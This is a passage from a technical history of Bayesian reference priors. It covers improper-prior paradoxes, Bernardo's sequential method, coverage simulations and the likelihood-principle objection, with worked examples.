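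Suppose we want the sum of squares θ = μ₁² + … + μ₁₀₀², and its true value is 100. The measurement error adds 1 to each squared observation on average, so the sum t of the squared observations is typically near 200. Bernardo (1998), in *Bayesian Reference Analysis*, gives the result of applying the flat prior to such data. Under the posterior, μᵢ has mean xᵢ and variance 1, so μᵢ² averages xᵢ² + 1. The posterior mean of θ is therefore t + 100 = 300, and the posterior standard deviation is √(2·100 + 4·200), or about 32, which puts the true value more than six standard deviations below the mean. The flat prior adds 100 to t, but correcting for the measurement error requires subtracting 100, which gives an estimate close to the true value.

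Adding more means does not help. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, consider the average of the squared means instead of the sum. As the number of means grows, the posterior for this average concentrates more tightly around the true value plus 2. Replacing the flat prior with a very wide proper one does not help either. If each mean has a normal prior with variance 1000, the posterior mean of the sum falls only from 300 to 299.5.

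The trouble arises because √θ is the distance of the point (μ₁, …, μ₁₀₀) from the origin, and in 100 dimensions the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r⁹⁹. A flat prior therefore gives the distance 2r a density 2⁹⁹ times that of the distance r. Although it is vague about each mean, it strongly favours a large combined size.

### Two measurements each

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott had published another example in 1948. An instrument with unknown error variance σ² measures each of n objects twice, and the objects have unknown and unrelated true values μ₁, …, μₙ. The aim is to estimate σ². Half the squared difference between an object's two readings has expected value σ², whatever the object's true value, so the mean S of this quantity over all the objects approaches σ² as n grows.

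Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, applies Jeffreys's general rule to this problem. Each μᵢ contributes an entry 2/σ² to the diagonal of the information matrix and σ² contributes n/σ⁴, so the prior is proportional to (σ²)^(−n/2−1). The posterior mean of σ² is then nS/(2n − 2), which approaches half the true variance as n grows. With 100 objects and S = 1, the posterior mean is 0.505 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.051, so a true variance of 1 is almost ten standard deviations above the mean. The maximum likelihood estimate also converges to half the true variance.

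Here the prior fails because there are so many nuisance parameters. Each unknown mean multiplies the prior by 1/σ, and with 100 means the prior density at σ² = 0.5 is 2⁵¹ times the density at σ² = 1. A flat prior on the means and a prior proportional to 1/σ² on the variance give the variance a posterior mean of nS/(n − 2), which is 1.02 in the example, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The flat prior on the means, which badly distorts the estimate of Stein's sum of squares, is therefore the right choice for estimating the variance.

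Berger and colleagues said in 2015 that they knew of no multiparameter example in which they would recommend Jeffreys's general rule. In high dimensions, they found that the prior it gives is always either too diffuse or too concentrated.

### The marginalisation paradox

In both examples, comparing the posterior with the truth reveals the failure, but Dawid, Stone and Zidek (1973) found a contradiction that appears without that comparison. Two statisticians are interested in the same quantity θ, and the model also has a nuisance parameter λ. The first sees all the data, uses a joint prior, integrates over λ, and finds that the posterior for θ depends on the data only through a summary t. The distribution of t depends on θ alone. The second sees only t and treats the problem as having a single unknown. Since the first statistician's posterior depends on the data only through t, some prior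 for θ should lead the second to the same posterior.

With a proper joint prior, there is always a prior for θ that gives the first statistician's posterior from t alone. Averaging that posterior over all the data sets that share a value of t leaves it unchanged, and by the rules of probability this average is proportional to p(t | θ) p(θ). An improper prior gives the data no probability distribution to average over, so this step can fail. Dawid and colleagues showed that it does fail in a range of routine problems.

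One of them concerns θ = μ/σ, the mean of normal data measured in units of their standard deviation. The usual prior for normal data, 1/σ, leads to a posterior that depends only on t = Σxᵢ / √(Σxᵢ²). Up to constants, the first statistician's posterior is

exp(−nθ²/2) ∫ ω^(n−2) exp(−ω²/2 + tθω) dω

where ω runs from 0 to infinity. The second statistician's likelihood is the same expression with ω^(n−1) in place of ω^(n−2). That single power is enough to cause the paradox. Take two observations. If t = 0, the second statistician can match the first only with a flat prior for θ. If t = 1, the matching prior must have only 0.62 times as much density at θ = 1 as at θ = 0. A prior cannot wait for the data, so no prior works.

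Lindley concluded in the published discussion of the 1973 paper that statisticians should stop using improper priors. Others thought the paradox was an illusion. In *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, Stone, Dawid and Zidek name Jaynes and Hirotugu Akaike among these sceptics and reply to two later authors who had claimed to find a flaw in the original argument. Abandoning improper priors would remove the formal contradiction but solve little else, since a wide proper prior reproduces Stein's error almost exactly.

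Bernardo instead blamed the use of one prior for all quantities of interest. Take, for example, the correlation ρ between two normal variables. All the proposed joint priors Bernardo knew of have the form g(ρ)/(σ₁σ₂)^a, and any prior of this form gives a posterior for ρ that depends only on the sample correlation. The two statisticians can agree only if a = 1, but Jeffreys's general rule gives a = 2.

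### One unknown at a time

Bernardo's remedy of 1979 was to ask first which unknown the analysis is about. The reason becomes clear if one splits Lindley's expected information in two, as Ghosh does in deriving the prior:

information about (θ, λ) = information about θ + information about λ once θ is known

Maximising the left-hand side treats both terms alike, so the prior can increase the second term while reducing the first. This happens with the pairs of measurements. The data determine the 100 means more precisely when σ is small, so the prior that maximises the total puts its weight on small values of σ, which makes the estimate of σ worse.

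The sequential method gives θ priority. With one nuisance parameter it has four steps.

1. Choose the quantity of interest θ, and describe the rest of the model by a nuisance parameter λ.
2. Hold θ fixed. Only λ is now unknown, so the one-parameter rule gives a conditional reference prior π(λ | θ).
3. Integrate λ out of the model with this prior: p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x | θ, λ) π(λ | θ) dλ.
4. The new model contains only θ. Apply the one-parameter rule again to get π(θ).

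The joint reference prior is π(λ | θ) π(θ). The method deals with the nuisance parameter λ first because how much we can learn about θ from the data depends on how uncertain λ is.

The steps are simplest when the possible values form a finite list, where the one-parameter rule gives them equal probabilities. Bernardo describes a question he was asked in the Galápagos Islands in the 1980s. Zoologists had examined 225 turtles on an isolated island, all of which differed in the same way from turtles on the mainland, and the question was how probable it was that every turtle on the island had this feature. Let N be the number of turtles on the island and R the number with the feature. If R is the quantity of interest, all its values from 0 to N are equally probable beforehand. If all n turtles examined have the feature, the probability that R = N is then (n + 1)/(N + 1). With n = 225 and N =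 10,000 this is 0.023, which no zoologist would accept.

But the question was whether R equals N, so θ has two values, yes and no. Given "no", R can be anything from 0 to N − 1, and step 2 gives each value probability 1/N. After step 3, step 4 gives "yes" and "no" probability 1/2 each. The posterior probability of "yes" is then

1 / [1 + (1 − n/N)/(n + 1)]

which for large N is close to (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.996 for the turtles. In De Morgan's case of 100 confirming instances, the odds move from about 10 to 1 against the law to 111 to 1 in favour.

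Jeffreys had assigned a lump of probability to a law by hand. With a reference prior, the lump follows from the wording of the question. This may seem too convenient, since a zoologist who instead asks what share of the turtles have the feature gets a prior with almost no probability on "all of them".

The method also discards irrelevant data when the quantity of interest is a ratio of two proportions. Suppose that in an electoral survey r₁ people choose party A, r₂ choose party B, and the rest choose other parties, and we want to estimate the ratio of A's support to B's. Bernardo and Ramón carried out the four steps for this problem and found that the posterior depends only on r₁ and r₂, not on how many people chose other parties. The prior is the Jeffreys prior for a coin, applied to the share of A among those who chose A or B. With 55 people for A and 45 for B, the probability that A leads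 is 0.841, whether the survey covered 100 people or 10,000.

### The mean, the standard deviation and their ratio

For continuous parameters with approximately normal posteriors, the steps reduce to two formulas. Let I be the Fisher information matrix for (θ, λ), with I_λλ its entry for λ. Let V be the inverse of I, with V_θθ its entry for θ. Then V_θθ is the variance with which one repetition determines θ when λ is also unknown, and

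π(λ | θ) ∝ √I_λλ

π(θ) ∝ exp { ∫ π(λ | θ) log (1/√V_θθ) dλ }

With one parameter, the Jeffreys prior is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the estimate. The second formula follows the same rule, except that the standard deviation may depend on λ, so one averages its logarithm over the conditional prior. If the conditional prior is improper, one averages over bounded ranges and then widens them, as in the one-parameter case.

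For normal data with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the information matrix is diagonal, with entries 1/σ² for μ and 2/σ² for σ. If μ is the quantity of interest, the conditional prior for σ is proportional to 1/σ. This prior is improper, so we restrict σ to a range from 1/c to c. The average of log(1/σ) over this range does not depend on μ, so the prior for μ is constant and the joint prior is 1/σ. If σ is the quantity of interest, the conditional prior for μ is flat and the prior for σ is 1/σ, so the joint prior is again 1/σ.

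Jeffreys's general rule multiplies the two diagonal entries before taking the square root, which gives the 1/σ² that he had set aside. He objected that this prior gives the wrong number of degrees of freedom. With n observations, the posterior for μ is a Student distribution with n degrees of freedom under 1/σ², but n − 1 under 1/σ, in line with the usual practice of subtracting one for each estimated parameter.

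Two observations are enough to show the difference. A third observation from the same source should fall between them with probability 1/3, whatever μ and σ are, because each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. Bernardo shows that the prior 1/σ gives 1/3 and the prior 1/σ² gives 1/2.

The sequential method therefore gives a derivation of the choice that Jeffreys had made by judgement. It also shows how far that choice extends. Take θ = μ/σ, with σ as the nuisance parameter. The information matrix now has the entries 1 for θ, (2 + θ²)/σ² for σ and θ/σ off the diagonal. Its determinant is 2/σ², so V_θθ = 1 + θ²/2. The conditional prior for σ is again 1/σ, and the joint prior is

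π(θ, σ) ∝ 1 / [σ √(1 + θ²/2)]

When θ is large, the data determine it only to within a roughly constant percentage, because any error in σ rescales θ. The prior therefore behaves like 1/θ, the usual prior for a scale parameter. Expressed in μ and σ, the prior is 1/[σ √(σ² + μ²/2)]. When μ is close to zero, it resembles 1/σ², the prior that was wrong for inference about μ alone.

This prior removes the marginalisation paradox for μ/σ. The extra factor 1/σ restores the missing power of ω, so the posterior becomes the second statistician's likelihood multiplied by 1/√(1 + θ²/2), and both statisticians give the same answer.

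### The product of two means

The four steps do not specify which bounded ranges to use when a conditional prior is improper. The choice makes no difference in the normal model, but it can in a problem that Berger and Bernardo worked on in 1989.

Suppose someone measures the two sides of a rectangle, α and β, once each, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and wants the area θ = αβ. If θ is fixed, the point (α, β) lies on the branch of the hyperbola αβ = θ where both sides are positive, and the nuisance parameter is its position along that curve. The measurement errors are the same in every direction, so equal small steps along the curve are equally easy to detect. The conditional reference prior therefore spreads probability evenly along the length of the curve.

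The hyperbola is infinitely long, so we restrict both sides to values below a large number c. The part of the curve inside this square has two long arms close to the axes, with a total length of about 2c for any θ. The second formula uses V_θθ, which equals α² + β² because an error in α changes the area by β times as much and an error in β by α times as much. Along each arm, the distance from the origin, √(α² + β²), runs almost evenly from 0 to c for any θ. The average of its logarithm is therefore the same for every θ, and π(θ) is constant.

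It remains to translate this into a prior on the sides. At the point (α, β), the hyperbolas for θ and θ + δ lie δ/√(α² + β²) apart. Pieces of equal length between the two curves must receive equal probability although they have unequal widths, so the density must compensate:

π(α, β) ∝ √(α² + β²)

With n measurements of α and m of β, the prior becomes √(nα² + mβ²). If the question is about α or β alone, the method gives a flat prior.

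Bernardo obtains the same result with the nuisance parameter λ = α/β. If the sides are kept below c, λ lies between θ/c² and c²/θ, so its range depends on θ. Using the same range of λ for every θ would give the prior √(α² + β²)/(αβ). This prior has infinite mass near α = 0, where the likelihood is positive, so the posterior is improper whatever the data. The bounded ranges must come from one fixed region for all the parameters of the model. According to Bernardo, the 1989 work showed that the heuristic arguments of 1979 needed more precise definitions in complicated cases like this.

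Stein had already suggested the prior √(α² + β²) in the 1980s, for equal numbers of measurements, while looking for intervals that contain the true product about as often as their stated probability. In 1986 the American statistician Bradley Efron used the problem to criticise objective Bayesian methods, because the right prior depends on which function of the means one wants to estimate. Bernardo agrees that it does and considers this unavoidable.

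### Many parameters in order

The 1979 method divided the unknowns into two groups, which can bring back the old difficulty when there are many nuisance parameters. In the example of 100 objects with two readings each, the quantity of interest might be the true value of the first object. If we treat the other 99 means and σ as one block and apply Jeffreys's general rule within it, the prior contains the factor 1/σ¹⁰⁰. The posterior for the variance again concentrates near half the true value, and the interval for the first object is about 30% too narrow.

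Berger and Bernardo (1992), in *Ordered group reference priors with application to the multinomial problem*, extended the algorithm to any number of groups, which the analyst arranges by inferential importance. In the finest version each group holds a single parameter. With the order θ₁, θ₂, …, θₘ, one starts at the end. One fixes all the parameters except θₘ, finds its conditional reference prior, and integrates it out. One then does the same for θₘ₋₁ in the model that remains, and continues until only θ₁ is left. The joint prior is the product

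π(θ₁) π(θ₂ | θ₁) ⋯ π(θₘ | θ₁, …, θₘ₋₁)

In regular models, the rule for θⱼ uses the precision with which the data determine θⱼ when the earlier parameters are known and the later ones are not. Sometimes each of these precisions is the product of a factor that involves only θⱼ and a factor that involves only the other parameters. If the range of each parameter also doesn't depend on the others, the reference prior is the product of the square roots of the first factors, and bounded ranges are not needed. For the 100 pairs, this prior is 1/σ whatever the order of the parameters, and the interval for the first object has the right width.

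Berger and colleagues recommend the one-at-a-time version in their survey because it uses information about only one parameter at a time, a case in which all the approaches to choosing a prior agree. They concede that it can be hard to carry out and that the two-group version is much simpler. When the unknowns are the probabilities of several categories, the two versions give different joint priors but the same posterior for the probability of interest.

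The method also gives a good answer in Stein's example. The sum of squares θ comes first in the ordering, followed by the 99 angles that describe the direction of the point. With k repetitions of the experiment, the estimate of θ has a standard deviation of about 2√θ/√k, so the prior for θ is proportional to 1/√θ. This prior is flat on the distance √θ, whereas the flat prior on the means gave a density that grew as the 99th power of that distance. For data with t = 200, the posterior for θ now peaks close to 100.

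### The price of an answer to each question

The reference prior therefore depends on the parameter of interest as well as the model. A researcher who wants to estimate both μ and μ/σ from the same normal data must do two analyses with different priors, and the two posteriors do not come from any single joint distribution. The researcher can use each posterior alone but cannot combine them to find, say, the probability that μ exceeds 1 and μ/σ is below 2. This is incoherent to a Bayesian who sees a prior as an opinion, because an opinion about μ and σ already includes one about μ/σ.

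Bernardo sees no contradiction in this, since reference priors are not meant as beliefs. He replies that vague knowledge about one quantity can be precise knowledge about another, and the flat prior on Stein's 100 means is a strong example. His reply is convincing when there is a single question, but less so for prediction or for decisions that involve all the parameters. That limitation started the search for single priors that serve many questions tolerably well.

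Like the one-parameter rule, the method is invariant to how one expresses the quantity of interest. With a single nuisance parameter, it is also invariant to how one expresses that parameter.

The order of the nuisance parameters is harder to justify. The research question determines the quantity of interest, but it seldom shows whether the third nuisance parameter matters more than the fourth. *On a Class of Objective Priors from Scoring Rules* (2017) lists this sensitivity to order as a limitation of reference priors. With m category probabilities, choosing the first leaves (m − 1)! possible orders for the rest, or 362,880 for ten categories. Berger and colleagues note in the 2015 paper that all these orders give the same posterior for the chosen probability. The joint posterior for all the categories, however, depends on the order.

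## How often the resulting intervals contain the truth, 1989 to 2026

A prior that many people will use routinely needs testing, and the usual test for a reference prior is coverage. Bernardo did not offer reference priors as anyone's beliefs, so they can't be tested by how well they describe an opinion. To measure coverage, one fixes a true value of the parameter, generates many data sets from the model, computes a 95% posterior interval from each, and counts how many of the intervals contain the true value. If about 95% do, the intervals also work as confidence intervals, which Neyman developed without priors. Bernardo and Ramón require that, in large samples, coverage be close to the stated probability for most parameter values. Berger and colleagues think there is no unambiguous objectivity to be found, and that the best one can do is find priors that carry little information in some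 sense and also perform well in tests like this one.

Every proper prior passes a weaker test. If θ is drawn at random from the prior, 95% intervals contain it exactly 95% of the time on average. That average can hide very poor coverage at particular values. For example, if the doctor whose prior is worth 20 successes and 20 failures has a treatment that in fact helps 30% of patients, her 95% interval after ten new patients contains 0.3 only about 15% of the time, compared with 92% under the Jeffreys prior. An improper prior has no such average, as Demortier, Jain and Prosper (2010) point out in *Reference priors for high energy physics*, so one has to check coverage value by value. *Coverage is not enough* (2026), a study of methods for cosmological data, gives three conditions that are each sufficient for the two kinds of coverage to agree: a prior built to match them, a large sample from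 a regular model, or a posterior that is close to normal.

Coverage is an average over data sets, so it can mislead about a particular one. Berger and colleagues give an example with two observations, each equal to θ + 1 or θ − 1 with probability 1/2. If the two differ, θ must be their midpoint. If they agree, θ is either one above or one below them. Always guessing one below in that case makes the whole procedure right 75% of the time. But once we have seen the data, we know that the guess is certain to be right if the observations differ and has a 50% chance of being right if they agree. The posterior from a flat prior gives these same probabilities. Good coverage therefore shows that a prior's intervals contain the truth about as often as they should in the long run, but not that "95%" is the right degree of confidence for a particular data set.

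### Where the agreement is exact

For the mean μ of normal data with known standard deviation σ, the reference prior is flat and the posterior is normal, with its centre at the sample mean x̄ and standard deviation σ/√n. The value that μ falls below with posterior probability α is

μ_α = x̄ + z_α σ/√n

where z_α is the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution. Now hold μ fixed and let the data vary. The limit μ_α lies above μ exactly when (x̄ − μ)/(σ/√n) is greater than −z_α. That ratio has a standard normal distribution, so this happens with probability α, for every μ and every sample size.

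Bernardo shows that when σ is also unknown, the reference prior 1/σ again gives intervals that contain the true mean exactly as often as stated. Jeffreys's general rule gives the prior 1/σ², whose 95% intervals contain the true mean 80% of the time with two observations and 94% with ten.

The agreement extends beyond the normal distribution. Berger and colleagues note that 1/σ gives exact coverage in every model that has only a location and a scale, including the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so frequent that it has no mean. The agreement also holds for the visitor waiting for buses. With the reference prior 1/θ, the 95% interval for the time between buses runs from the longest wait m to m × 0.05^(−1/n), where n is the number of waits. If the longest of ten waits is 12 minutes, the interval is 12 to 16.2 minutes. Intervals computed this way contain the true value exactly 95%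 of the time. For ten waits, a flat prior gives slightly longer intervals, which contain the true value 96.4% of the time.

### The result of Welch and Peers

Exact agreement is the exception, so the general question is how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate. B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers answered it in 1963 for regular models with one continuous parameter. For almost any smooth prior, the coverage of a one-sided limit differs from its stated probability by an amount of order 1/√n. The error falls to order 1/n if and only if

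d/dθ [ π(θ) / √i(θ) ] = 0

This means that the ratio of the prior to √i(θ) is constant, so only the Jeffreys prior qualifies. In these models it is also the reference prior. The result is independent support for Bernardo's method, because Welch and Peers never mentioned missing information and Bernardo's derivation does not involve coverage.

The restriction to one-sided limits is essential. John Hartigan showed in 1966 that for two-sided intervals the error is at most a constant divided by n, a result that *The Bayesian Way* (2025) sets out, and Bernardo notes that it holds for all sufficiently regular priors. The clicks of a radioactive source show why. The reference prior 1/θ for the rate is exact here at any sample size. A flat prior moves the posterior slightly upwards, with these results:

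| Waiting times observed | Upper 95% limit is above the true rate | Lower 95% limit is below it | Both hold (stated probability 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.3% | 90.4% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 95.9% | 93.8% | 89.8% |

The upper limits are correct too often and the lower limits not often enough, but these errors mostly cancel in the two-sided interval. Nearly any smooth prior therefore gives two-sided intervals with reasonable coverage once the sample is moderately large, so such coverage is weak evidence for a prior.

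The theorem also assumes continuous data. Ten tosses of a coin have only eleven possible counts of heads, so coverage jumps as the true chance of heads changes. The 95% interval from the Jeffreys prior, with 2.5% of the posterior probability in each tail, contains the true chance in 96% of experiments when that chance is 0.21, but in only 87% when it is 0.22. The uniform prior does better at 0.22, with 95% coverage, but worse at 0.02, with 82% against 98% for the Jeffreys prior.

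With nuisance parameters, the condition of Welch and Peers becomes an equation that depends on the quantity of interest. According to Berger and colleagues, the equation usually has many solutions, which can differ between quantities, and sometimes no prior satisfies the equations for all the parameters at once. For the variance of normal data, the prior 1/σ is a solution and the prior from Jeffreys's general rule is not. Bernardo reports that statisticians have checked that reference priors typically satisfy the equation, though not always. Because so many priors satisfy it, the equation can be used to rule out a prior but seldom to choose one.

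### The product of two means

These results all concern large samples or models with a convenient symmetry. Estimating the area of a rectangle from one measurement of each side involves neither. Berger and Bernardo (1989), in *Estimating a Product of Means*, studied this problem using the reference prior √(α² + β²) and the flat prior that most people would have used.

Bernardo's 2005 chapter reports a simulation that generated 4,000 pairs of measurements for each of five pairs of true side lengths. For each pair of measurements, it calculated the value that the area had a 5% posterior probability of falling below, then checked whether the true area was below that value. This should happen 5% of the time.

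| True sides | Flat prior | Reference prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 2 and 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 3 and 3 | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| 4 and 4 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 5 and 5 | 3.7% | 4.6% |

The simulation error is about 0.35 percentage points, so the reference prior is clearly closer to the target in every row. With sides of 2 and 2, though, it still misses by about four times the simulation error. The table covers only squares and only one end of the posterior, and the two priors could compare differently in a long thin rectangle. The theory of Welch and Peers gives no guarantee for a single observation of each side, so the result is better than could be expected.

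### A signal above a background

Particle physicists often count the collisions of a certain kind that a detector records. The expected count is εσ + μ, where σ is the cross section, the rate of the process being studied (not a standard deviation), ε measures how many collisions took place and how efficiently the detector caught them, and μ is the background, the expected number of similar-looking events from other causes. The physicists want to estimate σ, about which they may know almost nothing, but they usually know a good deal about ε and μ from other measurements.

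By convention the field used a flat prior for σ. Demortier and colleagues describe how combining it with a common prior for the detector's efficiency, a normal distribution cut off at zero, gives an improper posterior for a single count, so an upper limit on σ has no meaning. Software still produces a limit because numerical integration stops at a finite value of σ.

They proposed informative priors for ε and μ and a reference prior for σ alone. The informative priors are gamma distributions, which can represent either an estimate with its uncertainty or the outcome of an auxiliary count. For fixed ε and μ, the reference prior for σ is

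π(σ | ε, μ) ∝ ε / √(εσ + μ)

They had to choose the bounded ranges with care, as in the product of means. Limiting σ, ε and μ separately gave a prior that could lead to an improper posterior, and limiting the product εσ instead of σ fixed this. They also tried averaging the model over ε and μ before deriving the prior for σ, which made almost no difference to the posteriors.

To check coverage, they fixed σ, averaged over the priors for ε and μ, and imagined repeating the measurement more and more times. The coverage of 95% upper limits and 68% central intervals converged to the stated values. This is reassuring about the calculations, but it gives little reason to prefer this prior to a flat one, whose coverage would also converge in a regular problem.

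Searches that find few events or none are a harder case. Suppose there is no background and ε is known to be 1. After zero events, the 95% upper limit on the signal is 1.92 with the reference prior and 3.00 with the flat prior. If the true signal is 2, there is a 13.5% chance of finding no events, which makes the reference prior's upper limit too low, so its coverage is only 86.5%. The flat prior's upper limits never fall below 95% coverage in this problem, but its lower limits do. For a true signal of 0.05, the flat prior's 95% lower limit is too high in every experiment, whereas the reference prior's is right 95% of the time. A physicist who only wants to report upper limits, and who thinks excluding a real signal is the worse mistake, has a reason to prefer the flat prior.

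The method also has an advantage when an experiment records no events. The standard confidence limit on the signal is then 3.00 minus the expected background, so the limit becomes stricter as the expected background grows, and an expected background of 3 excludes any signal at all. But an experiment with no events has no signal events, whatever the expected background. The reference limit stays between 1.92 and 3.00 and rises slowly with the expected background.

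Bayesian intervals more generally can have poor coverage when the quantity being estimated cannot be negative. *Constructing confidence intervals for constrained parameters via valid prior-free inferential models* (2026) compares Bayesian intervals for a constrained parameter with intervals that need no prior. As the true value increased, the coverage of the Bayesian intervals rose to a peak, dropped well below the stated 90% or 95%, and then slowly recovered. The prior-free intervals stayed close to the stated level throughout but were longer.

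Demortier and colleagues also applied their method to real data on how often top quarks appear singly, from the D0 experiment at the Tevatron collider near Chicago. In one channel, which had about 500 events in 50 bins, the precise form of the prior hardly mattered. They advise treating reference results from small samples as preliminary and checking how much those results change with the prior.

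### Paired organs

Small clinical trials on eyes, ears or forearms pose a further problem because each patient contributes two correlated outcomes. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (Wen and Li, 2026) compares several priors for such trials. In its model, each organ of a patient in group i responds to treatment with probability πᵢ, and if one organ responds, the other does too with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the same in every group. The calculation is simple in terms of uᵢ = (1 + γ)πᵢ, the probability that at least one of a patient's two organs responds.

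Only patients with at least one response carry information about γ, and a group of mᵢ patients is expected to contain mᵢuᵢ of them. The Fisher information about γ is therefore proportional to the sum of these numbers, and Jeffreys's general rule multiplies the prior by its square root:

√(m₁u₁ + m₂u₂ + … + m_g u_g)

The prior depends on the ratios of the group sizes. With 10 patients in one group and 100 in the other, the factor is proportional to √(u₁ + 10u₂), which gives more weight to high response rates, mainly in the larger group. The reference prior drops this factor because the first step of the method rescales the prior for γ to a total of one for each fixed set of uᵢ. This leaves a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for each uᵢ and a separate prior for γ. The reference prior does not depend on the group sizes in this model, but for the product of two means it does depend on the ratio of the sample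 sizes.

For each setting, Wen and Li simulated 1,000 trials with two treatment groups and a control group, all of equal size. They computed 95% intervals for the difference in response rate between each treatment group and the control group. The figures below are for ten patients per group, a response rate of 0.2 in the control group and γ = 0.3. The last column is for the Wald interval, a standard non-Bayesian interval based on a normal approximation.

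| True differences from control | Flat | Jeffreys | Reference | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 96.2% | 91.9% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 95.5% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| 0 and 0.2 | 92.9% | 93.1% | 95.7% | 91.4% |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 94.2% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

All three priors beat the Wald interval. When the two treatments are equally effective, the flat prior comes closer to 95% than the reference prior. When they differ, the reference prior is usually the closest, which is partly why Wen and Li recommend it. That advantage needs some caution, because with groups of equal size the Jeffreys and reference priors differ only by the factor √(u₁ + u₂ + u₃), which shifts the posterior for each response rate by less than a tenth of its standard deviation. The two priors perform almost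 identically in the first three rows, as expected, but they differ by up to 2.6 points in the last three, a gap that is hard to explain by so small a factor. With 100 patients per group, every method was within about one point of 95%.

The simulated groups were all the same size, so the simulations could not test the Jeffreys prior's dependence on the ratios. One of the real data sets had very unequal groups: 216 patients with an inherited eye disease, in four genetic types with 28, 21, 19 and 148 patients. The largest difference between types was 0.306 with the reference prior and 0.304 with the Jeffreys prior, and both 95% intervals were about 0.10 to 0.51.

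## The objection that the prior depends on the experiment, 1979 to 1997 and after

Bernardo's method gives one prior for the rate of a radioactive source when the experimenter times the clicks and another when the experimenter counts them. Subjective Bayesians, who use a prior to describe what someone believes, see this as a mistake, because the choice of measurement does not change what anyone knows about the source. Statisticians usually argue the point with an example in which the two experiments also produce the same data.

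### Three successes in twelve trials

A researcher gives a treatment to twelve patients and three recover. If the plan was to treat exactly twelve, the probability of three recoveries is 220 θ³(1−θ)⁹, where 220 is the number of ways to place three recoveries among twelve patients. If the plan was instead to treat patients one at a time until the third recovery, the last patient must be a recovery. That leaves 55 arrangements, so the probability of needing twelve patients is 55 θ³(1−θ)⁹. Statisticians call the first plan binomial sampling and the second negative binomial sampling.

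Each patient contributes Fisher information of 1/[θ(1−θ)]. Under the first plan there are always twelve patients, and under the second the expected number is 3/θ. The information about θ is therefore 12/[θ(1−θ)] in one case and 3/[θ²(1−θ)] in the other, and the reference priors are the square roots:

| | Twelve patients fixed in advance | Stop at the third recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 220 θ³(1−θ)⁹ | 55 θ³(1−θ)⁹ |
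| Reference prior, up to a constant | θ^(−1/2) (1−θ)^(−1/2) | θ^(−1) (1−θ)^(−1/2) |
| Posterior | Beta(3.5, 9.5) | Beta(3, 9.5) |
| Posterior mean | 0.269 | 0.240 |
| Posterior probability that θ exceeds 1/2 | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The second prior gives more weight to small values of θ because the second plan measures them better. Waiting for three recoveries takes on average 300 patients if θ is 0.01 and six if θ is 0.5. This prior is improper, with infinite mass near zero, but the posterior is always proper because the experiment cannot end without a success.

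With r successes in n trials, the posterior mean is (r+½)/(n+1) under the binomial reference prior and r/(n+½) under the negative binomial one. The relative gap between them depends mostly on the number of successes. Thirty successes in 120 trials give 0.252 and 0.249, which hardly matters. One success in 100 trials gives 0.0149 and 0.0100, and a safety regulator might well care about that difference.

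### The likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, two experiments that yield proportional likelihoods for θ provide the same information about it. Sprenger quotes the principle from a 1984 monograph by Robert Wolpert and James Berger. Berger became Bernardo's main collaborator soon afterwards. Here one likelihood is four times the other at every θ, so by this principle the two researchers should draw the same conclusions.

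Bayes's theorem respects the principle as long as the prior stays fixed, because the constants 220 and 55 cancel when one rescales the posterior. The doctor whose opinion is worth 20 successes and 20 failures arrives at 23/52, or 0.44, under either plan. The conflict arises earlier, because deriving the prior involves averaging over all the data that the experiment could produce. The first plan could have produced anything from zero to twelve recoveries, and the second could have gone on for hundreds of patients. Outcomes that never occurred therefore affect the prior.

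Significance tests break the principle in the same way. If θ is 1/2, the probability of a result at least as low as the one observed is 7.3% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second, so only the second researcher gets a result significant at the 5% level. Bayesians have long used examples like this to criticise significance tests, so it is awkward for a Bayesian method to have the same defect.

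The prior's dependence on the experimental plan has a benefit. Welch and Peers showed that the Jeffreys prior, which changes with the plan, gives the most accurate one-sided limits. Anyone who wants reference priors to have good coverage for each experiment has to accept some conflict with the likelihood principle.

### Combining and stopping experiments

Kass and Wasserman describe how one analyst can reach two different answers from the same data. Suppose the analyst tosses a coin eight times and gets two heads, then keeps tossing until the next head, which comes on the fourth extra toss. That makes three heads in twelve tosses. If the analyst starts with the reference prior for the first eight tosses and uses the posterior as the prior for the rest, the final mean is 0.269. Starting with the reference prior for the last four tosses and then adding the first eight gives 0.240. With a fixed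 prior, the order would make no difference.

An analyst can avoid this by deriving one prior for the whole experiment. The expected number of tosses is 8 + 1/θ, so the prior is proportional to √[(8 + 1/θ) / (θ(1−θ))], and the posterior mean is about 0.26 in whichever order the analyst takes the tosses. But the reference posterior from earlier data then cannot serve as the prior for new data of a different kind. Each time such data arrive, the analyst has to derive a new prior and reanalyse all the data so far.

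Sprenger asks which prior applies when an experiment stops at the tenth success or the hundredth trial, whichever comes first, and the tenth success arrives on trial 100, so both conditions are met at once. Bernardo's method gives an answer, because the information is again the expected number of trials divided by θ(1−θ). The expected number of trials is close to 100 when θ is well below 0.1 and close to 10/θ when θ is well above it. The prior therefore changes from the form for a fixed number of trials to the form for a fixed number of successes as θ increases, and the posterior mean lies between 0.0995 and 0.104.

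Bernardo's method does not determine a prior if nobody recorded the stopping rule, or if the researcher had none and stopped when it seemed a good moment. A subjective Bayesian can still analyse those data, as long as the decision to stop depended only on results already seen. This is probably the most practical form of the objection, since plenty of data come without a stated stopping rule.

### What the subjectivists objected to

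Bernardo's 1979 paper appeared with a printed discussion that he later called very lively. The objections are especially clear in the comments published alongside his 1997 dialogue with Irony and Singpurwalla. One commentator was Lindley, whose measure of information Bernardo had used and who, in his 1965 textbook, had looked for standard priors for the usual problems.

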